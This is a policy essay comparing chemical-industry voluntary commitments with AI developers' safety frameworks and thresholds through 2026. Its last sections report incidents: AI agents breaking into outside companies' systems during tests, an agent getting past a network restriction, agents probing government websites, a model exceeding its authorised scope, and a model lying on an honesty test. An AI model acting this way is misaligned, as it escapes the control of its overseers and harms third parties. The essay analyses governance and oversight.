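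Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that DuPont's chairman, Irving Shapiro, had a senior executive, Richard Heckert, work with Congress and EPA on drafts of this law. Shapiro later called the bill "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had simply fought it. Maxwell and Briscoe describe the law as requiring companies to test new chemicals extensively at their own expense, but GAO's account shows that it usually did not. Maxwell and Briscoe do not report which clauses DuPont asked for, so the company's part in the drafting doesn't prove that it weakened the law. The case does show why a company's support for a binding rule needs checking against what the rule requires.

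Congress rewrote the Act in 2016. EPA can now order a company to run tests, whereas previously it had to make findings and issue a formal rule. Two environmental groups, EDF and NWF (2023), defended this change in a court brief. Congress also dropped the requirement that EPA choose the least burdensome restriction, and told the agency to reach a decision on each new chemical before it goes on sale. Bergeson and Engler (2026), in *TSCA Chemical Safety*, count the weak testing power and the "least burdensome" requirement among the old law's most debilitating limits.

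The new arrangement has produced the opposite complaint. Engler (2026) told a Senate committee in March that if EPA finds anything more than a low hazard in a new chemical, it concludes that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, however much testing the company has done. He said the agency reasons that somebody might exceed safe exposure levels in the future. If he is right, companies again have little reason to pay for tests, because a good result won't change the decision.

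The European Union went further with REACH, its law on the registration and control of chemicals, which the GAO compared with the American Act. Under its basic rule of "no data, no market", a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a chemical in a year must register it and supply safety data before selling it. The duty depends on quantity, so it applies even if the regulator has no reason to suspect the chemical. Casper and colleagues defend a similar registration rule for AI.

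"No data, no market" slightly overstates what the law does. A company must supply information, but the information may be poor, and regulators still have to decide what to do if it is alarming. The main advantage over the 1976 Act is that a company can't sell a chemical without supplying data on it, which gives the company a reason to produce the data.

### DuPont's promise about CFCs

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases DuPont sold as Freon. James Lovelock, a British scientist, had found that nearly all the CFCs ever released were still in the atmosphere. Molina and Rowland proposed that the gases drifted up to the stratosphere, where they broke down and released chlorine. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom could destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone,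 more of the sun's ultraviolet light would reach the ground, and more people would develop skin cancer.

DuPont accounted for more than half of American capacity to produce chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 one of its vice presidents told Congress that the theory that CFCs deplete ozone was "purely speculative", according to Multinational Monitor (1990). He had some grounds for saying so, because nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. DuPont and other companies gave academic scientists $3 million to $5 million for research, and DuPont asked legislators to wait two or three years for the results. It also promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

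DuPont used the promise at a Nevada legislative hearing on 30 April 1975, when a committee considered a bill to ban aerosol cans in the state from 1980. Clark Coffman, from DuPont's Freon division, said that waiting for the research would be more appropriate than acting on a theory, and that legislators might have to rescind a law passed now. According to the Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Environment & Public Resources Committee Minutes* (1975), he also told them that DuPont would voluntarily withdraw the products if the studies showed them "to be deleterious to the ozone". When a member asked for a deadline for the studies, Coffman said the end of 1977.

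Here a company offered legislators an if-then commitment while asking them not to pass a bill. This is direct evidence of the tactic that critics suspect AI developers of using. It doesn't show that the tactic worked, because the legislators also heard from local businesses, including a packaging plant with about 35 workers whose manager said the ban would close it. Coffman also did not oppose all legislation. He said federal action would matter more than a state ban and that Congress was likely to pass something that session.

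The condition also varied between statements. In Nevada it was damage to the ozone layer. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, quotes an advertisement in the *New York Times* of 30 June 1975 in which DuPont said it would stop if "reputable evidence" showed that some of the gases "cause a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer". The advertisement's condition is much harder to prove, because someone must show both that the gases destroy ozone and that the loss endangers people. The Nevada minutes are a secretary's summary, so Coffman may have used other words. None of the versions specified how much ozone loss would be enough, or who would decide whether the evidence was credible.

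Others acted before the research was finished. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its aerosols. Its successor, SC Johnson, says this happened "during a period of uncertainty and scientific inquiry". Oregon banned CFCs in aerosols the same year. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences supported Molina and Rowland's theory but advised the government to postpone regulation, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*. Federal agencies proposed a phase-out the following month, and the United States ended most use of CFCs in aerosols in 1978.

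The promise did not prevent the first American restrictions, which came within four years of the *Nature* paper. The expert report that Coffman had asked legislators to wait for arrived before his deadline and broadly confirmed the theory, but DuPont went on making CFCs for refrigerators, foam and solvents. The company had never said in advance whether a prediction would count, so it could say that the Academy had endorsed a prediction and that nobody had observed any harm.

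When the Academy later predicted that ozone would fall by 16 percent, EPA proposed in 1980 to extend its restrictions to other uses. DuPont helped to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose the extension. In 1982 and 1983, however, the Academy cut its estimate of the eventual loss to between 2 and 4 percent. The Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

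In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, although researchers still disagreed about its cause. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, used standard models to project the effects of growing CFC production. Nearly every scenario led to significant ozone loss. That September DuPont called for an international limit on emissions.

DuPont's explanation reversed the position it had taken in Nevada in 1975, when it treated uncertainty as a reason to delay a law for two or three years. In 1986 the company still saw no immediate danger from current emissions, but it now thought that resolving the main uncertainties could take decades. It therefore concluded that it would be "prudent" to limit emissions while the research continued, and it treated the greater uncertainty as a reason to have a law.

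Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve CFC production by the end of the century, and DuPont supported it. Soon afterwards, measurements from aircraft linked chlorine to the Antarctic ozone hole. On 22 February 1988 three senators challenged DuPont to honour its promise. Heckert, by then DuPont's chairman, replied on 4 March that the company stood by the promise but that the evidence did not "point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

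On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had declined by 1.7 to 3 percent, and linked the loss to CFCs. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. On 24 March, less than three weeks after refusing the senators, Heckert wrote to them that DuPont would phase out CFCs completely. The company gave no date at first but later aimed for the turn of the century (Glas, *Du Pont's position on CFCs*). In October 1991 it brought the date forward to 1996 (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991).

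### Evidence, law and the market for substitutes

Heckert said that DuPont had acted as soon as it had hard evidence, and the dates in March 1988 support him. The company first refused, then agreed after a major report appeared. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. In *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the *Los Angeles Times* wrote that people generally regarded the senators' letter as an embarrassment to DuPont, but the letter alone had not changed Heckert's answer.

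Maxwell and Briscoe think the decisive change came in 1986, before there was any proof of what had caused the ozone hole. By then Steed and the director of the Alliance believed that strict American regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. EPA officials were calling for an immediate 85 percent cut. A treaty offered a slower timetable and would also bind DuPont's European competitors, which had gone on selling CFCs for aerosols after American companies had to stop. DuPont wanted 20 to 30 years to move away from CFCs, while EPA wanted ten.

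DuPont also had commercial reasons to accept limits. The loss of the aerosol market had left American producers with too much capacity, and the price of CFCs had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and they were difficult to make, so few small producers could compete with DuPont's research staff. But no customer would pay such prices while CFCs were available, so the market for substitutes depended on governments restricting them.

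This explains why nobody needed to discuss money in March 1988, since the company had worked out the economics two years earlier. It also casts doubt on DuPont's claim that it had simply followed the science. DuPont did not stop after the Academy's 1976 report or its 16 percent estimate, when stopping would have meant giving up a large business with no replacement ready.

The commercial explanation has limits too. DuPont was selling about $600 million worth of CFCs a year and could not be sure of replacing that income. Electronics companies later switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a DuPont product, and Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, conclude that the treaty needed political pressure, scientific knowledge and economic incentives together. The scientific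 evidence best explains when DuPont made its own decision. The coming law and the new market probably explain why the company accepted the 1988 evidence as sufficient but had not accepted earlier, less conclusive evidence.

A company can also make its own promise harder to keep. When DuPont stopped funding research into substitutes in the early 1980s, it lengthened the time it would need to stop production if the condition were ever met. In 1986 it said that alternatives were still about five years away, and blamed the market and regulators for not providing "the needed incentives". Its promise to stop would have been more credible if it had kept preparing to do so.

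### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's best-known attempt to regulate itself had no if-then trigger. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade body, adopted Responsible Care in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could suffer for another's carelessness.

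*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes how the programme worked. Every member of the association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices for areas such as pollution prevention, emergency planning and dealing with customers. The codes required companies to have certain procedures but not to achieve particular results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but chose its own target. It also assessed its own progress, with no outside check required. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently broke the rules, but it had never done so.

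To find out whether this was enough, King and Lenox used the Toxic Release Inventory, a public record of the emissions American factories have had to report to the EPA since 1987. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies over ten years. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much pollution a plant of a given size and type would normally produce and measured how far each plant was above or below that figure.

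When Responsible Care began in 1990, its members polluted more than similar companies that had not joined. Dirtier companies may have wanted the protection of a respectable label, or members may have reported their emissions more carefully. Over the next six years, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. However, that test could detect changes only in companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. King and Lenox therefore hesitate to say that Responsible Care made its members' performance worse, but they found no evidence that it improved it.

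The industry's total emissions fell by almost half over the period, so a member could truthfully point to a large improvement. Only a comparison with non-members showed that membership didn't explain it. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, while members continued at much the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the companies outside it. Their models explain little of the variation between companies, and the codes covered more than emissions.

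In 2002 an industry representative replied that a new management system had since replaced the codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King later reported more encouraging results in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*: members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced the toxic chemicals they generated. Responsible Care also appeared to have raised chemical companies' share prices by making the public less worried about them. Barnett and King found that the programme had reduced the damage that one member's troubles did to the rest of the industry.

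Reassuring the public is harmless if the companies have become safer. During the years that King and Lenox studied, members of Responsible Care benefited from the label but did not improve faster than other companies. Critics need to show this kind of shortfall if the forestalling model is to count against a voluntary measure. Neither study shows that legislators dropped a law because of Responsible Care. Self-regulation in the American nuclear industry, by contrast, appears to have reduced the risk of accidents, according to research that King and Lenox cite. The industry's own inspectors could turn to a government regulator when a company would not cooperate. They did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

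### Who defines the trigger and who pays for the evidence

DuPont could have made its 1975 promise much stronger by naming an outside body to judge the evidence. If it had agreed to stop when the National Academy of Sciences predicted an ozone loss above a set figure, anyone could have checked whether that condition was met in 1976, and again when the estimate fell in 1982. Instead, the company spent thirteen years deciding for itself whether the evidence was good enough. An AI developer that sets its own threshold and reports its own test results has the same freedom, even if the threshold is more specific than "credible evidence".

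The timing of a trigger matters as much as who controls it. Suppose a factory releases one unit a year of a gas that never breaks down, and scientists can detect damage only once there are 15 units in the air. A company that promises to stop when damage is detected can keep its promise and still leave all 15 units in the air. CFCs behaved somewhat like this, so a promise to act on observed harm gave little protection. AI frameworks are better designed in this respect because most of their thresholds depend on what a model can do in a test, before it has hurt anyone. But they face a similar problem if a developer publishes or loses control of a model's weights before the test results are clear, since nobody can recall every copy.

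Someone must also decide what happens while the evidence is unclear. Under Kehoe's rule and the 1976 Act, sales continued, so companies gained from each year without a conclusion. Under REACH, a company cannot sell without data, so it gains by producing some. Anthropic followed a similar rule when it activated its stricter protections in May 2025, but a company can relax a rule it adopted voluntarily, which European chemical companies cannot do with REACH.

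Making companies pay for tests is reasonable, since they profit from the product and taxpayers would otherwise bear the cost. The danger in the lead case came from also letting the industry control the research. A legislature could separate funding from control by charging companies for studies that a public body commissions and whose results the companies cannot withhold. The CFC research was closer to this arrangement than Kehoe's was. Companies paid for some of the early work, but public scientists produced the decisive findings, and McFarland's place on the 1988 panel probably made it easier for DuPont to believe them.

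Those scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's permission. Patterson could measure lead in the environment without asking Ethyl, the company that sold the additive, and King and Lenox could compare chemical plants because the law required them all to report. Outsiders can't test an unreleased AI model without the developer's permission, so if legislators leave access voluntary, the developer will control both the trigger and most of the evidence, as Kehoe did with lead.

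DuPont's example is also less encouraging than it first appears, because the company supported limits on CFCs once those limits would create a market for its substitutes. A frontier developer that pauses because of a dangerous capability can still sell its older models, and perhaps release a restricted version of the new one, but it gives up much of the return on an expensive training run while its competitors carry on. Its position would be closer to DuPont's in 1976, when stopping would have been costly and the company decided that the evidence was not yet good enough.

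## Who sets AI thresholds and what happened when they were reached

Frontier developers describe their thresholds in more detail than DuPont described its "reputable evidence", but they also decide for themselves when a model has crossed one. Most of the record of how this works comes from Anthropic, which published the first safety framework, revised it eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and logged every change. Its competitors have documented less, so a long list of Anthropic's retreats partly reflects its openness.

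### Who decides at each step

Anthropic can change its Responsible Scaling Policy without permission from anyone outside the company. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who oversees the policy, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish each new version by the day it takes effect.

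Anthropic's own experts test the models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the officer then make "the ultimate determination" about whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The officer also interprets the policy where its wording is unclear. The board and the Trust hear about the decision afterwards, unless the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger from other companies' models, in which case both must approve the report.

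Outside reviewers can criticise these decisions but cannot block them. Anthropic must commission a full external review only if a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the published version leaves out so much that readers could not judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, see an almost complete copy of the report, and can publish their disagreements. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to request a review of any Risk Report, and it must approve the choice of reviewers. Another outside firm checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

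Anthropic has since offered more access than its policy required. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic, which he runs, has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They can learn a great deal this way, but Anthropic invited them and no law requires it to keep them.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also write their own thresholds and judge their own models, as Gallagher complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. One of her examples is Google's framework, which calls for new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini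 3 model. It scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro.

The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied, and later added that Google had done further safety evaluations before the launch. A week after that, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model, though she may be wrong. A high score on abstract puzzles doesn't show that a model is dangerous, but the rule was about when to test, and the score seems a clear case of a "material increase in performance". If a developer can decide that a model needs no new test, it can avoid finding out whether the model has crossed a threshold.

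### Thresholds that moved as models approached

Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that could survive and copy itself without human help would automatically need stricter protections. In October 2024 the company turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which would lead only to more testing and faster preparation. The company said it had chosen the original threshold while still working out what the threats were, and no longer thought such abilities called for the stricter protections.

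The same revision relaxed rules that Anthropic had failed to follow. In its public log of changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late. The new policy extended the interval between tests from three months to six. In one area, the company had not designed its tests to provide the sixfold safety margin that the first policy called for, and the new policy replaced that margin with a more general requirement. Anthropic extended the interval because the shorter one had rushed its researchers, and it replaced the margin because nobody could predict a model's abilities well enough to set a precise one. It also reported the lapses voluntarily. But a company usually can't extend a legal deadline that it has missed.

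In March 2025 Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for the next level of danger by the time it had built models at the current one. In May it activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its stricter protections against chemical and biological weapons. On 14 May it also narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. The new text excluded all sophisticated insiders, while the earlier text had excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state.

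Anthropic argued that this danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause it than theft by one of the few employees capable of stealing the model. This argument about the threat is reasonable, but the company could have made it a year earlier. Making it in the month the standard took effect left Anthropic with less to do to comply.

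The next threshold concerned AI research. Anthropic had promised that once a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, the company would write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that such a model might pursue its own goals. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy and dropped both the entry-level threshold and the promise of an affirmative case.

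Some revisions made the policy stricter. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, and in 2026 it gave the Trust its powers over external review. But when a model came close to a threshold that would have required something expensive, the text usually changed in ways that made compliance easier. This pattern doesn't prove bad faith. People often discover that a rule is badly drafted only when they apply it, and the same discovery would have led a regulator to amend a law, although the regulator would not have been saving its own money by doing so.

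### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic described version 2.2 of its policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until the company's protections kept the risk acceptable. If the protections weren't ready in time, it would have to pause. When it announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks".

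In the new version, Anthropic makes a few promises regardless of what others do. It will keep protections against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3, publish Risk Reports, and maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that it describes as ambitious but not binding. It moved the more demanding protections, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone.

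Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has built, or is about to build, a model that crosses its threshold for automating research, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can already make that argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

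Suppose Anthropic finishes such a model in January and expects a careless rival to have one by April. Anthropic has no clear evidence of a lasting lead, and its rival isn't safe, so neither promise applies and Anthropic may carry on. Not knowing what the rival was doing would also remove the duty to delay, whereas under the old policy, doubt about whether a model was safe was a reason to add protections.

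Anthropic's policy had always allowed some exceptions to its commitments, and GovAI traces how they widened. The first version had a footnote for an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to act. The third version makes a lower level of protection the default, which Anthropic will raise if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

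Anthropic's main reason was that no developer can control the total risk. It argued that if it paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports that Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Anthropic also thought the old policy made honest testing harder. Announcing that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to stop, which gave everyone involved a reason to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. Karnofsky, who helped invent if-then commitments and led the rewrite, felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable call. This is a serious criticism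 of if-then commitments, because when a developer tests its own models, its conclusions become less trustworthy as the required response becomes more demanding.

Critics reply that a promise a company can rewrite was never a commitment. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They argued that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training runs costing billions would not tolerate promises that reduced their returns. Even a company founded for the sake of safety, in their view, would therefore come to behave like any other.

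The prediction was good, but "no commitment" is a slight overstatement. Anthropic did put the ASL-3 protections in place, despite some drawbacks for itself and its customers, and kept them after the rewrite. The old policy worked as a commitment as long as the company could bear the consequences of keeping it. It failed on the promise to pause, which would have affected the company's business most and which Anthropic dropped before it was tested.

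The two GovAI researchers disliked the rewrite at first but became more positive as they studied it. They worried most that Anthropic would now be more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a believable warning to governments because it was costly, and a report that calls the risk too high while defending the release would cause less alarm. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. Still, they had never thought a pause likely, so they considered the loss smaller than other critics did.

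They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause later, which would tempt it to claim that its own models added hardly any risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its models. They preferred the third option, and they valued the Risk Reports especially because they cover models that Anthropic uses internally before releasing them to the public. But they noted that the company would still be evaluating itself, and that it could have volunteered more, such as a minimum safety budget or a board vote before releasing very capable models.

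Their most pointed criticism is that if no company can be careful on its own, as Anthropic reasoned, only a rule that binds all of them will work, and Anthropic should have campaigned harder for one. Anthropic's reasoning is also a problem for anyone who offers voluntary frameworks as an alternative to law, because the developer with the strongest framework had concluded that it could not keep its central promise without a binding rule.

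The Roadmap has produced at least one result. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways round its own chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bounty programme combined. It set a deadline of 1 January 2027 and said it had moderate confidence of meeting it. Anthropic completed the goal on 6 October, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). It ran the comparison and graded the result itself, but the goal had a date and a measurable standard, which the old promises about future levels of protection mostly lacked.

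### Crossing the threshold for automated research

The highest threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also crossed if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly due in large part to automation.

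Doubling means making two ordinary years of progress in one. Suppose that in an ordinary year developers use three times as much computing power and get three times as much out of each unit, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when a single year brings that much. Doubling researchers' output would not be enough, because twice the work doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

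Anthropic changed the definition again on 8 July 2026, after someone asked about a case in which AI tools greatly sped up research while other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. The company decided that this would not count, because the threshold was meant to mark the start of a dramatic acceleration. That is a fair reading of the threshold's purpose, but it means that a developer could come to depend on AI for most of its progress and still be below the threshold.

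METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as they stood on 15 July, a week after that change. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. An outside reviewer's view of whether the threshold had been crossed therefore differed from the company's, and the reviewer could publish it.

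Alongside the review, METR released the results of an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. METR estimated that scores on a broad index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The central estimate was just below the threshold of 2, but the plausible range, 1.5 to 2.8, included values on both sides of it. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings and the policy together and thought the threshold had "already been crossed", as quoted in the newsletter thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

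Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and had told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen from current models. On 9 November, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

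The declaration supports part of Anthropic's case for rewriting its policy. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause, the company announced that it had crossed it, based on a forecast, without waiting for proof. DuPont took thirteen years to reach a similar point. A company filing for a stock market listing also has strong legal reasons to tell investors the truth, so the new policy may not fully explain the announcement.

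But the declaration came less than nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, which was the most expensive consequence of reaching a threshold under its old policy. That policy had a similar threshold, and by Karnofsky's account its security requirement would probably have meant a pause or something close to one. Anthropic might have interpreted the old wording differently, so it's not certain that it would have had to stop.

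The new policy's requirements are lighter. Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security projects, keep and analyse logs of all its important AI development work, examine its models for bad behaviour, and publish Risk Reports on its progress. It is unclear whether Anthropic must also seek outside review. That duty applies when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has so far attributed the crossing to models it expects to build. On a literal reading, the company could have met its threshold without having any model that triggers the review.

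METR's investigation also shows the limits of invited scrutiny. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, but kept the right to remove confidential material from what METR published. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company had removed a lot of material and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a guide to going faster, as reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He is probably right, but the company under review still decides how much of the evidence the public sees, although METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether its findings depended on it.

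### Disputed thresholds at OpenAI and xAI

OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, of which "High" and "Critical" are the most serious. In 2025 it treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and added safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classed as "High" in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher, that classification should also have triggered safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions. OpenAI wrote at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but conceded on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

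OpenAI said its framework was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity in the text. Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, a safeguard that depends on an ability nobody can measure may never be required. Anthropic faced the same kind of uncertainty in May 2025 and put its protections in place because it could not rule out the danger.

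xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a much clearer threshold. In August 2025 it promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. xAI explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher answers that dishonesty is arguably more dangerous in a model that carries out tasks by itself. Precise numbers, which critics often ask for, made the breach easy to see but did not prevent it.

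The most serious case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI named on 1 September 2026 as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and began releasing two days later. OpenAI's original framework barred further development of any model whose risk was still at that level after safeguards. OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, Axios reported, and gave the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. If those refusals hold, the remaining risk is lower and the release is consistent with the idea behind the original framework. It was again up to OpenAI to judge whether they hold well enough.

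| Threshold | Rule | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons, May 2025 | ASL-3 protections unless it could show the model was safe enough | Activated them as a precaution, after narrowing the security standard |
| OpenAI: "High" in biology, 2025 | Safeguards before release | Added safeguards and released the model |
| xAI: more than 50 percent on a test of dishonesty, August 2025 | No deployment | Released a model that scored 71.9 percent and said the limit did not cover it |
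| OpenAI: "High" in cybersecurity, February 2026 | Cyber safeguards and, on critics' reading, misalignment safeguards | Released the model and called the second requirement ambiguous |
| OpenAI: "Critical" in cybersecurity, September 2026 | Originally, no further development if the risk stayed this high after safeguards | Released a restricted version and kept the full capabilities for selected testers |
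| Anthropic: automated AI research, November 2026 | Security and monitoring projects, with a delay only in certain competitive situations | Declared the threshold met, then announced limited delays |

In four of these six cases, the company added protections or restrictions that users would notice or that burdened the company. Reaching the threshold did not keep a model off the market altogether in any of the six. Those who wrote the frameworks may count this as success, since an if-then commitment is meant to make a model safe enough to release. That view would be more convincing if someone other than the developer had confirmed that the safeguards were sufficient.

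### What caused the delays of 2026

In 2026 developers stopped work, which gives defenders of if-then frameworks stronger evidence than added safeguards do. These decisions cost money, and many critics had predicted that no company would ever make them. How much they support the frameworks depends on whether a threshold caused them.

The best example of a possible threshold crossing leading directly to a restriction is from August. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased Astra model would reach the "Critical" level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stronger controls, according to Reuters. It did so before anyone had proved the danger. OpenAI also stopped some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

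In July, however, a large group of OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The attack gave OpenAI an urgent reason to tighten its controls regardless of what its framework required, and Axios reported that the company would rewrite its safety rules as a result. Outsiders can't easily tell how much OpenAI would have done in response to the threshold without the incident.

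On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to things its models had already done. It said it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, but didn't say who else would have to agree.

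OpenAI then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is close to how an if-then commitment should work, since the company found a problem in testing and held the model back before release. But the reports describe a judgement about the model's behaviour and don't mention a published threshold that required the decision, so a careful company without any framework could have done the same.

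Anthropic's record is similar. After disclosing in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, it halted outside cyber testing and paused its riskier training for several weeks. In November, with no such event, it postponed the start of training on its next model to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and said it would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei said that no safety incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the training delay, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

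The policy did not obviously require these delays either, since it calls for one only when Anthropic has a clear lead or all its competitors are safer. Amodei presents them as first steps towards rules he wants legislators to adopt for everyone. Management therefore chose them, though METR's findings and the newly met threshold probably made the choice easier to justify inside the company. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of that minimum. It did use the extra time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its systems.

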